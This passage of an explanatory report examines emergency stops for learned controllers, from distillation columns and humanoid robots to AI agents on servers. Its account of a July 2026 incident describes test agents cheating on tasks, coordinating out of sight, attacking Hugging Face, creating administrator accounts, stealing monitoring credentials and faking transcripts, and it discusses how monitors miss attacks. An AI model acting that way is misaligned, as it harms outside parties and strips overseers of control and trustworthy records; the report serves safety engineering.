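Other researchers see no reason to remove the filter. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat it as part of the controller's environment, like a wall. They prove that if the filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, a controller that learns the best behaviour with the filter in place will, combined with the filter, perform as well as the best safe controller. They recommend training with the most permissive safe filter available and keeping the same filter in use afterwards.

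In experiments with a simulated car, one version of the filter allowed a move only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards. There were no safety violations during training, and the car's final performance matched or beat that of controllers trained without a filter. Another version used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe, and some violations occurred. Both versions relied on a trained fallback to brake, so neither would count as a non-learned stop.

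A filter can also compensate for a bad controller. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports tests of a poorly trained driving controller in four simulated traffic scenarios. Without the filter, the controller averaged 7.0 to 28.6 collisions per 30-second run, depending on the scenario. With the filter, it had none. If the filter stays on, a controller may learn to work with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots that trained and competed with the same filter learned tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides.

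The argument for leaving the filter on is sound as long as the filter stays on, but the German survey suggests that safeguards on factory machines often don't. Taking the guard off an ordinary conveyor exposes people to a belt that runs as it did before, whereas switching off a learned controller's filter can expose them to a machine that has never had to avoid them on its own.

Reliance also makes periodic testing less useful. Suppose a filter develops hidden faults at the same rate as the pull-cord, 0.04 a year, and staff check it every month. It is then broken about 1/600 of the time. If the controller proposes something dangerous once a year, an accident happens about once every 600 years. But if it does so every few minutes, almost every fault leads to an accident before the next check, or about one accident every 25 years. An owner can watch for growing reliance by counting how often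 the filter intervenes.

### The trial that is missing

None of these experiments both gave a capable agent a reason to keep going and put the final element out of its reach. The controllers in the filter experiments couldn't touch their safeguard, but they were small networks that steered robots and cars and had no evident way to plan around a stop. The language models could plan, but each of their stops depended on code, settings, files or replies that they controlled.

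A good next experiment would be to wire the red button on Palisade's robot dog to a contactor on the battery and leave the model with all the software access it had before. The model could not hold the contactor shut by editing a program, so the experiment would test what it does instead. It might keep patrolling until the power went off, keep the dog away from people who could press the button, or try to talk them out of pressing it. Biyani and colleagues similarly want future trials to let agents influence whether and when anyone sends a stop request.

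Such a trial would have to be large, because even if the button worked 100 times out of 100, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 3%. The researchers would also have to check that the contactor was as far out of reach as they believed, because, as Perez recounts, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026.

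## Emergency stops on learned controllers in plants and robots

For 35 days in early 2022, a learned controller set valves on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them, at a chemical plant in Japan. The plant's older safety equipment stayed in place around it. This arrangement is about as close as industry has come to a pull-cord on a learned controller.

Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that built the controller, describes a column at the chemicals company JSR that separated two substances with similar boiling points. The controller had to keep the liquid at the right level and use as much waste heat as possible while rain and snow kept changing the air temperature. Conventional automation couldn't do this, so experienced operators had always set the valves by hand. There were two valves, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient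 une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents.

Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. It trained the controller in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then compared the controller's choices with live data and old operating records, including records of past problems, while veteran operators judged whether its instructions made sense. The controller moved a real valve only after these checks. The project took 18 months.

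During the trial, people had little to do except watch, and JSR shipped the product. In 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller after it had run for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control to hold the liquid level, and that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several such controllers now run the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports early results showing that the unit uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity.

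These figures come from the product's own vendor. The announcements also omit how often operators took over or a safety system tripped, which would be more informative about the emergency stop than the steam figures are.

### Two control systems in one plant

A process plant usually has one system for running the process and another for shutting it down. The control system continuously reads sensors and adjusts valves to keep temperatures, levels and flows near their targets. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and acts only when a reading crosses a fixed limit, putting the plant into a safe state. Yokogawa's control system, CENTUM VP, can work alongside such safety systems, as well as emergency shutoff devices and fire protection.

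At JSR, the learned controller took over a job in the everyday control system. In the usual arrangement, steam passes through two valves in a row, one controlled by the everyday system and the other by the safety system. As with the storage tank's shutdown valve, the safety system can stop the flow by closing its own valve, whatever the everyday controller does. This works only if the safety system's program is also protected from tampering, which the plant that Triton hit had failed to ensure.

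Some protections are on the wrong side of that divide. An interlock is a rule that blocks an action until certain conditions hold, for example preventing heating until there is liquid in the column. Yokogawa credits "existing interlocks and other safety functions" with keeping the JSR trial safe, and lists interlocks among the functions of CENTUM itself. The trial's equipment included a software package for exchanging data with CENTUM, which suggests the learned controller ran on a separate computer.

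That may be changing. Yokogawa has sold AI control as a standard CENTUM function since 19 November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA reports that the function runs inside the field control station, which also runs the ordinary control loops. An interlock programmed into that station would share a processor and power supply with the learned controller, so one hardware fault could disable both. Such a fault wouldn't affect the separate safety system, but a buyer should find out which protections run in which system.

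The new version also includes a learned sensor, which estimates a concentration or a product's quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. The estimate could be useful for everyday control. But if an engineer used it to trigger a shutdown, the stop would contain a trained component, and a wrong estimate could leave the plant running when it should stop.

### Why the order of a shutdown matters

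A pull-cord that cut all power at once would be a poor emergency stop for a distillation column. Perez explains that stopping a process plant abruptly can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent.

Steam boils the liquid at the bottom of a distillation column, and cold water condenses the vapour at the top. Butadiene, a flammable raw material for rubber, takes roughly 400 kilojoules per kilogram to boil, so one megawatt of heat from the steam makes about 150 kilograms of vapour a minute. If someone cuts the power to the cooling pumps while steam keeps flowing, that vapour has nowhere to condense, and the pressure rises until a relief valve opens. Flammable gas then escapes unless the valve leads to a flare or a recovery system.

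A safe shutdown therefore stops the heat first and keeps cooling. Springs can do part of this without a program. Engineers choose a steam valve that springs shut when it loses power or air pressure, and a cooling-water valve that springs open. One lost signal then moves both valves to their safe positions, much as a broken pull-cord stops a conveyor. But a spring can't run a pump, so the cooling may need a backup supply, and other steps have to happen in order over minutes or hours.

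US law reflects this. Perez cites a rule from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, that requires plants handling dangerous chemicals to write down when an emergency shutdown is needed and to assign the shutdown to qualified operators. Even when a court orders people out of a workplace because of imminent danger, federal law lets those needed for a safe and orderly shutdown remain.

A plant can shut down in a set order and still follow the principle that a person at an emergency stop shouldn't have to think about the consequences. The person decides only whether to press one button. The safety system's fixed program then carries out the shutdown in an order that engineers worked out beforehand.

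### Who runs the column when the AI is off

An operator may also want to switch off the learned controller without shutting down the plant. JSR and Yokogawa planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, but Yokogawa doesn't describe the plans in its account. The obvious replacement for the controller is a person, since operators ran this part of the column before and conventional automation couldn't.

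Yokogawa says one benefit of AI control is that highly experienced operators no longer have to work the valves around the clock. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, says the retirement of such operators is one of the industry's problems. Together, these points are slightly worrying because after ten years of AI control, the switch back to manual might work perfectly, but the operator taking over might never have run the column manually.

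That would be a hidden fault, like a seized bearing. A plant could test for it in much the same way, by having each shift run the column by hand every few months. The money the AI saves on steam would cover part of the cost of that practice.

### Turning off the AI but not the cooling

Google's data centres have an easier fallback. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls cooling at several of the company's sites. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system picks the settings that should use the least energy within its safety limits and sends them to the data centre.

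The local control system checks those settings against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then take over. The transfer is gradual to avoid jolting the equipment.

Leaving AI mode doesn't stop any pumps. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cutting power to the cooling would soon cause the overheating that the stop was meant to prevent. The safe state therefore requires a person or an automatic system to keep cooling the building.

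Gamble and Gao report energy savings of around 30% compared with performance before the AI took control, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. They gave up some savings by deliberately keeping the system within a narrow operating range.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that establishes it, because the system may only predict outcomes and choose the best one. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) call their own algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres, which supports the reinforcement learning label but doesn't prove it. The distinction hardly matters for an emergency stop, since trained networks choose the settings either way.

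Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, give much more detail about their controller, which ran the chilled-water plants at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Its 12 outputs were target values and on-off commands for equipment. Every five minutes it evaluated about 100,000 combinations of them.

The facility managers' limits came in two kinds. There were 59 on the commands themselves, which the program could check exactly. Another 24 applied to future readings, such as a water temperature, which it could only predict. For those it asked several networks and treated their disagreement as a measure of doubt:

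predicted reading + α × disagreement ≤ limit

α sets how cautious the controller is. Say the limit is 7 °C, α is 1, and the networks predict 6.7 °C on average with a spread of 0.4 °C. The average plus α times the spread is 7.1 °C, so the controller rejects that combination even though the average prediction is within the limit.

This check is part of the learned controller, and it fails if all the networks are wrong in the same direction. In the trials, both the AI and the ordinary rules sometimes exceeded limits on future readings, partly because people had set some of the limits too tight. They did so at comparable rates. The building's own management system provided a separate check. It could alter an unsafe command before passing it to the equipment, and could switch back to the ordinary rules. According to the survey, the rules also took over when the limits left the AI with no safe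 action.

### A fallback that runs every other day

To measure the savings fairly, Luo and colleagues alternated control daily between the AI and the rules for three months at each site. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

The schedule also tested the fallback, perhaps unintentionally. Alternating days for three months meant up to 90 handovers, about half of them from the AI to the rules. A pull-cord switch tested monthly would take almost four years to be operated 45 times. Because the rules ran the building for a full day each time, staff would have noticed a fallback that took over properly but then let the building warm up by lunchtime. The handovers were all planned, so there is some doubt about whether one would work during a fault.

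Unlike the JSR controller, which learned in a simulator, this one retrained every day on data from the real building, which raises the question of what to do with the record of a stop. Luo and colleagues favoured data from days when the AI was in control, because the rules did much the same thing every day, so the networks learned little from them. This was fairly safe during the trials because the handovers were scheduled by date.

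In ordinary service, operators take over when something looks wrong, so excluding the hours after each takeover would introduce the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned about. Including those hours would make the controller's results depend partly on energy used under the rules, unless the log showed who was in control during each five-minute interval and which commands the building system had changed.

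Neither this controller nor JSR's had any evident way to interfere with its own stop. The chilled-water plant's controller could change twelve settings, and the one that hands control back to the rules was not among them.

### A robot that needs power to stand still

Cutting the power to a walking humanoid robot makes it fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a humanoid is safe only while its balancing controller keeps working.

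The Siemens researchers built a small work cell around a Unitree G1, a humanoid that carried cubes between two stations. If a person pressed the emergency stop or walked through a light curtain, a safety controller sent a wireless message to a program on the robot. The chain had no contactor, and the program stopped the robot by telling its walking controller to halt and stand. The message system also stopped the robot if the connection failed, and restarting it required a manual reset.

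Detecting the person, processing the signal and getting the message to the robot normally took no more than about 0.12 seconds, but the robot then needed between 0.3 and 1 second to come to a stop. A robot can stop fairly fast with both feet on the ground, but in the middle of a step it has to put its foot down first, and a controller that brakes too hard can topple the robot.

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, assuming an ordinary wireless delay. If the message takes as long as the system allows before declaring the connection lost, the total is nearer 1.3 seconds. The usual formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so the curtain would have to be 1.8 to 2 metres from the robot, plus a small allowance for the curtain's resolution. The whole cell measured 3 metres by 1.5. The robot can also walk towards the person,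 which makes the required distance longer.

In 12 trials, the team broke the connection in four different ways, and each time the robot came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds. That's encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%.

Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop that cuts a motor's power with two contactors. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or roughly one in 15,000 years of operation. They can't calculate the same rate for the humanoid, because nobody has established how often its balancing controller fails.

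Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the robot's halt to a category 1 stop. The halt seems closer to the forbidden category 2, because the robot stands with its power on and its controller keeping it upright. They leave the classification open until someone establishes whether and when the power goes off.

### Stopping the planner and keeping the balance

In the Siemens cell, the controller that makes the robot walk also has to stop it. Engineers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, and when they do, the stop depends on a learned component.

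How much this matters depends on what else the learned part does. Suppose a language model decides where the robot goes and what it picks up, and a separate, smaller network keeps it balanced. The small network receives no information about the job and has no evident way to plan around a stop. An emergency stop could cut off the language model through a circuit it can't reach and leave the small network running. The stop would still rely on a trained network, but the language model, the part most likely to resist, couldn't interfere. If one large network did both jobs, a designer couldn't cut off the planning without making the robot fall.

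Another approach is to keep the robot in situations where a stop would work. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed fallback controller that brings the robot to rest, and a neural network that predicts from the robot's current position and speed whether the controller would succeed. If the predicted chance of success falls too low, the system intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. This is a bit like limiting a belt's speed to what its brake can handle. However, as Ding and colleagues point out, the learned prediction is a probability, not the sort of guarantee a certifier can use.

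ISO has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed. Until one does, a factory can certify the button, the light curtain and the safety controller, but not how the robot responds to them. The cheapest precaution is a fence that keeps people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

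### Which machines can simply lose power

The test is what a machine does when nothing is controlling it.

| Machine | If it simply loses power | What its emergency stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Level conveyor | Coasts to a standstill | Cut the power |
| Robot arm bolted to the floor | Brakes clamp the joints | Slow the arm if there is time, then cut the power |
| Distillation column | May build up pressure | Shut off the heat first and keep cooling |
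| Data-centre cooling | Lets the servers overheat | Hand over to fixed rules |
| Walking humanoid | Falls | Keep its balance until it is somewhere it can't fall |

For the first two, it makes no difference whether the controller is learned. The other three need something to take over. The replacement should be simpler than the learned controller and have its own power, sensors and access to the equipment. Otherwise, the fault that made someone press the button may also disable the replacement.

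A replacement controller also has to keep working after the stop, whereas a contactor has nothing more to do once it is open. Suppose a humanoid's balancing controller fails once in every 1,000 hours of standing, and a technician takes two hours to arrive. The chance that the robot falls before the technician arrives is about 0.002, slightly more than the 0.0017 chance that a pull-cord tested monthly fails when someone pulls it. If the robot instead knelt or sat down within ten seconds and then cut its own power, the chance of a fall from this cause would be about three in a million.

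Several machines can lose power safely only because they have a part designed for it. A loaded uphill conveyor would roll backwards without a mechanical backstop. Robot arms have brakes that clamp when the current stops, and steam valves have springs that return them to a safe position. For a humanoid, the equivalent might be knees that lock in a crouch, or a base with wheels.

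## Stopping AI agents that run on servers

Like a conveyor, a server can lose power without falling on anyone or releasing gas. An AI agent is harder to stop than the server it runs on, because its work usually involves several computers with different owners, and the others can continue that work after one is switched off.

### Six places to cut an agent off

Suppose a company has an agent tidy its customer database overnight. A language model on an AI provider's computers produces the commands. A program on a rented server carries them out, using a password to access the database on a third machine. At two in the morning, an employee notices that the agent is deleting the records of real customers.

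| Where to cut | Who can do it | How fast | Could the agent affect it? | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The AI provider, or the customer by cancelling its access key | Seconds | Only by getting another model or key | Commands already running, scheduled jobs |
| Executing program | Whoever administers the server | Seconds | Yes, with administrator rights | Jobs it started separately, automatic restarts |
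| Credentials | Each service that accepts them | Seconds to hours | Yes, if it can create accounts or find other passwords | The agent, and any work that needs no password |
| Network | Whoever runs the network | Seconds | Yes, if it can change network settings | Work inside the isolated machine, jobs elsewhere |
| Machine | The server's owner | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if it can start new machines | Copies on other machines |
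| Building power | Data-centre staff | Seconds | Hardly | Copies in other buildings |

These speeds are rough and assume that someone with the right access is already at a keyboard. None of the six cuts restores a deleted customer record.

If the AI provider cuts off the model, the agent's program gets error messages instead of commands. But a script that the program has already started keeps deleting customer records until it reaches the end of its list. Some programs also switch to another provider's model when the first one fails, which is normally a useful feature. And if the company runs a model with downloadable weights on its own server, there is no outside service to cut off.

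Ending the program is closer to pulling a cord. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has two main signals for this. The first lets the program clean up before it exits, but the program can also ignore it. The second ends the program immediately and can't be blocked. Software that manages many programs commonly sends the first signal, waits 10 or 30 seconds, and then sends the second. This resembles a category 1 stop, in which the machine slows under control before a timer cuts the power. But the stop doesn't latch unless somebody turns off automatic restarts.

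How quickly a cancelled credential stops working depends on how the service checks it. Some services check with the issuer every time. Others accept a signed pass with its own expiry time, so a pass that is valid for an hour may keep working for the rest of that hour after it is cancelled.

In this example, the employee should probably revoke the database password first, even though the agent will keep running. That protects the customers from the agent, its script and any copy using the same password. The employee also has to close any open connections, because many databases check a password only when a program connects.

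At least one commercial product stops agents by blocking the credentials they need. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. This is plausible for credentials that MuleSoft's customers control, but an agent may also find passwords that belong to somebody else, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

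### Power that is built to stay on

Opening the main switch between a data centre and the grid would not stop an AI agent running on its servers, because companies design data centres to keep running when grid power is lost. Batteries take over at once and typically last for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel.

Many data centres also have an emergency power-off button, mainly for fires and electrical accidents. It has to disconnect the servers from the batteries as well as from the grid, or the backup system will keep them running. It often cuts the cooling too, which would be dangerous if the servers didn't stop producing heat at the same moment.

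The button is often less fail-safe than a pull-cord. In a common design, pressing it sends current to a coil that trips the circuit breakers. If a wire in that circuit breaks, the button no longer works and the servers keep running, whereas a broken wire in the cord's loop stops the belt. Designers choose this arrangement because otherwise one loose wire could shut down thousands of customers' services.

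A full test is also expensive because it switches off the building. If hidden faults appeared at the pull-cord's assumed rate of 0.04 a year and nobody ran a full test for ten years, the button's average chance of failing when pressed during that period would be a little under one in five.

Even a working button may only shift an AI agent to another building, because companies often keep spare copies of important programs elsewhere, ready to start when the first one loses power. As Axios puts it, there is "no single plug to pull". The button also cuts power to everyone else with a server in the building, so whoever presses it has to think about the consequences first, and ISO wants emergency stops to work without that deliberation.

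### Agents that nobody knew to stop

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

About 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The three investigators estimate that an internal research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered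 the rest.

The agents seem to have been looking for a way to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them. METR points out that they could have received full marks by just submitting the strings.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
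|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline, rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at about 01:30, for reasons METR could not establish |
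| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the model family's workloads shut down and locks its weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version from the same family |

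The stop on 5 July worked only temporarily. ISO's 1996 standard calls for finding out why a pull-cord tripped before resetting it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes fixing the security flaw it had found and removing the shared password. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know how significant the board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

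The next interruption may have been an accident. METR's analysis identified eleven agents that did the most to coordinate the attack, and all of them had stopped by early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, because agents from two batches with different starting times stopped together and METR saw none of them discussing a budget about to run out. It didn't examine the ends of their records to confirm this. Much of the attack was over before anyone deliberately stopped it.

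### Who stopped the attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a language model that sorts its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The trigger therefore relied partly on a learned model, but the cut-offs did not. Staff cancelled the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, and asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's machine they had taken over. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 58 hours after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

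These measures protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, because their programs and model were on OpenAI's computers. METR describes one agent that took the errors as a sign of an overloaded service and decided to wait, and another that posted on the message board that its access no longer worked. Neither resisted the stop, but both were still running, and over the following days agents turned to OpenAI's internal systems.

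OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and the company began stopping ExploitGym runs that day. Nearly five hours after the alert, an agent was still able to create an administrator account. That afternoon, agents read secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, the kind of tool that had raised the alert. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

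The agents that did this on 19 July relied partly on security keys that earlier agents had stored, which they found and used to regain administrator access. Some of them ran on a different internal model. Ending a program doesn't remove its files, so a later agent can continue its work even if nobody restarts the program.

Stopping the main test took hours, and stopping everything related to it took about ten days. Recognizing the problem took much longer. The link to Hugging Face came nearly eight weeks after the first observations in May and more than three weeks after the advice on 27 June not to stop the run. A kill switch that worked in one second would have saved very little of that time. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

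### Pause unless it is a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. A monitoring model reads other models' actions and their chains of thought, the text they write while working out what to do. If it flags something serious, an automated system pages researchers and security engineers at any hour. For the most severe alerts, these staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

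Responders no longer need to prove that something is dangerous before stopping it. If they are still unsure after half an hour, they pause it. On 27 June, staff had already traced the alert to agents using an unapproved message board, so under this rule they could hardly have called it a false alarm.

The procedure doesn't qualify as a non-learned stop because a trained model triggers it. The paging system, the clock and the command that ends a run are ordinary software, and people make the decision between the alert and that command. After the alert goes out, the stop doesn't depend on a trained component or on the agent's cooperation, provided the agents can't reach the systems that carry it out.

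It could also take an hour rather than 30 minutes, because OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. According to noze's summary, the Hugging Face attack involved roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or an average of about 160 an hour. Most of them happened on a single day, so an hour's delay that day would have allowed more than twice that average.

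If nobody answers the page, the activity can continue. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically in that case, which would make the procedure more like a pull-cord that stops the belt when the cord goes slack. It eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That would remove the wait for a person, but every false alarm would stop real work. Staff might treat such a monitor much as workers treated the conveyor switch that the goats kept setting off.

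### How good is a learned trigger?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its monitors existed before July, but they weren't running on these tests. This was like a pull-cord that ends before the pulleys, where accidents are most likely. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or tested with tools. For its more powerful Astra-class models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools.

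The claim about the extra day is probably slightly overstated, because OpenAI used findings from its investigation to make its monitor better at spotting these particular behaviours, and the next incident may involve different ones.

The monitor also depends on records that the agents may be able to alter. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. Every case it found was small and easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, not a safety monitor. A conveyor pull-cord usually doesn't have this weakness, because the inspector who pulls it doesn't rely on the belt's own speed readings.

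Anthropic has published figures for a monitor of this kind, used with its older Claude Opus 4.6 model. Axios reports that the company ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor never caught 20 of them, caught 8 every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times out of ten. It therefore caught the attack in between 23% and 47% of all runs.

Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so real ones might be easier to catch. But if a monitor missed half of all emergencies, the emergency stop would fail at least half the time, however well the final cut-off worked. By comparison, a pull-cord that is tested monthly fails about once in 600 pulls.

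A second trigger helps if it monitors something different from the first. The alert on 19 July came from a tool that detected unusual account activity without needing to read any model's reasoning. The two triggers wouldn't be fully independent, though, because an agent that avoids attracting attention may set off neither.

OpenAI is also trying to reduce how often anyone needs to stop an agent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognizing a broken task and either asking for help or stopping. This could prevent many incidents, but unlike a pull-cord, it doesn't give people a way to stop an agent.

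### When a company closes its own service

A month earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn two models in a much simpler way. Perez recounts that the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards, ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

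Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, according to a news report that Perez cites. It could refuse requests at its own service, so it didn't need to find the agents that were using the models, and it didn't need the models to cooperate. However, commands that customers' agents had already started could still finish, and customers could switch to other companies' models.

This stop also stayed on until someone dealt with the reason for it. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. In July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after taking the affected service offline.

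The main drawback was that the stop had only one section. A large plant can halt one line and leave the others running, but this stop also cut off users who had done nothing wrong, including people defending computer networks. A stop that works can still be a mistake. Anthropic complied with this one but objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

In July, OpenAI was in much the same position as Anthropic in June. The research model ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could have cut it off whenever somebody decided to. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights can't do this, because other people's copies keep working.

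### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Both events came too late for Perez's study of AI incidents, which uses a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez coded 1,400 entries and excluded 187 in which AI played only a minor part in the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was over didn't count as stopping it.

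Built-in technical cut-offs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government bodies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Most of those lacked legal authority, but 51 of 64 cases of physical harm lacked a technical means of stopping the system. So did 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

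This is weaker evidence about agents on servers than it seems. Of those 30 agentic systems, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. The physical harms include 18 cases involving chatbots and similar systems, many of which concerned self-harm or bad medical advice.

"Technical capacity" also covers more than an off-switch. In one of Perez's examples, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had brakes but no system that could tell the trailer from the bright sky and trigger them. The trigger was also the weak point at OpenAI.

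Perez classes only two cases in the record as a system resisting a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up a political subject after its operators first tried to correct it. Agentic systems were stopped more often than simple tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%, although Perez can't say why.

Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, did the first round of coding separately, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed beforehand. In about 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Because most incidents had no stop, two coders guessing in the right proportions would have agreed nearly two-thirds of the time. The models agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also reviewed 24 of the harder cases on which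 both models agreed and changed five.

The split between legal and technical gaps has no measure of agreement. It also depends on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar material as legal gaps, even though reliable screening for them isn't technically feasible. The 80% figure comes from a catalogue of things that went wrong, which will miss most of the occasions when somebody quietly stopped a system in time, so it doesn't estimate the chance that an AI stop will fail.

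### Off-switches in the chips

All the cut-offs described so far need someone who controls the service, the server or the building and is willing to act. A switch inside the chip could work without that person. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license". Without one, as Axios explains, the AI system would lose its computing power.

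If each licence expired and needed renewal, the design would be fail-safe in the same way as a tensioned cord, because the chip would stop when an expected signal failed to arrive. With 30-day licences, a chip would keep running for an average of 15 days after a decision to refuse renewal, and the entire attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five days. Hourly licences would stop chips much sooner, but an hour-long fault at the licensing office could then shut down chips in legitimate use.

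A slow version of chip licensing might still be useful for denying computing power to a company that refused to stop a dangerous system, but it would be a poor way to stop an agent from damaging a customer database. Whoever issued the licences would also become a very attractive target, since anyone who stole the signing keys could keep any chip running.

The idea is not yet ready for use. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all such chips. Even then, data-centre chips already installed without a licence check would keep working until their owners replaced them.

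## What machine rules, AI laws and company policies require of a stop

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires unguarded conveyors beside walkways at surface mines other than coal mines to have either emergency stop devices or railings. The stop devices must be placed so that someone who falls on or against the conveyor can readily turn off the motor, and the railings must prevent such a fall. A mine operator can therefore comply by installing railings alone, which probably explains the "and/or" in MSHA's report on the death at the Texas sand plant.

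It is reasonable for the rule to accept railings, for the same reason that guards take priority over cords. The stop option makes more sense for a person who falls onto a belt and rides beside the cord than for one whose sleeve goes under a roller. But the rule doesn't require that the switch latch or that anyone test it.

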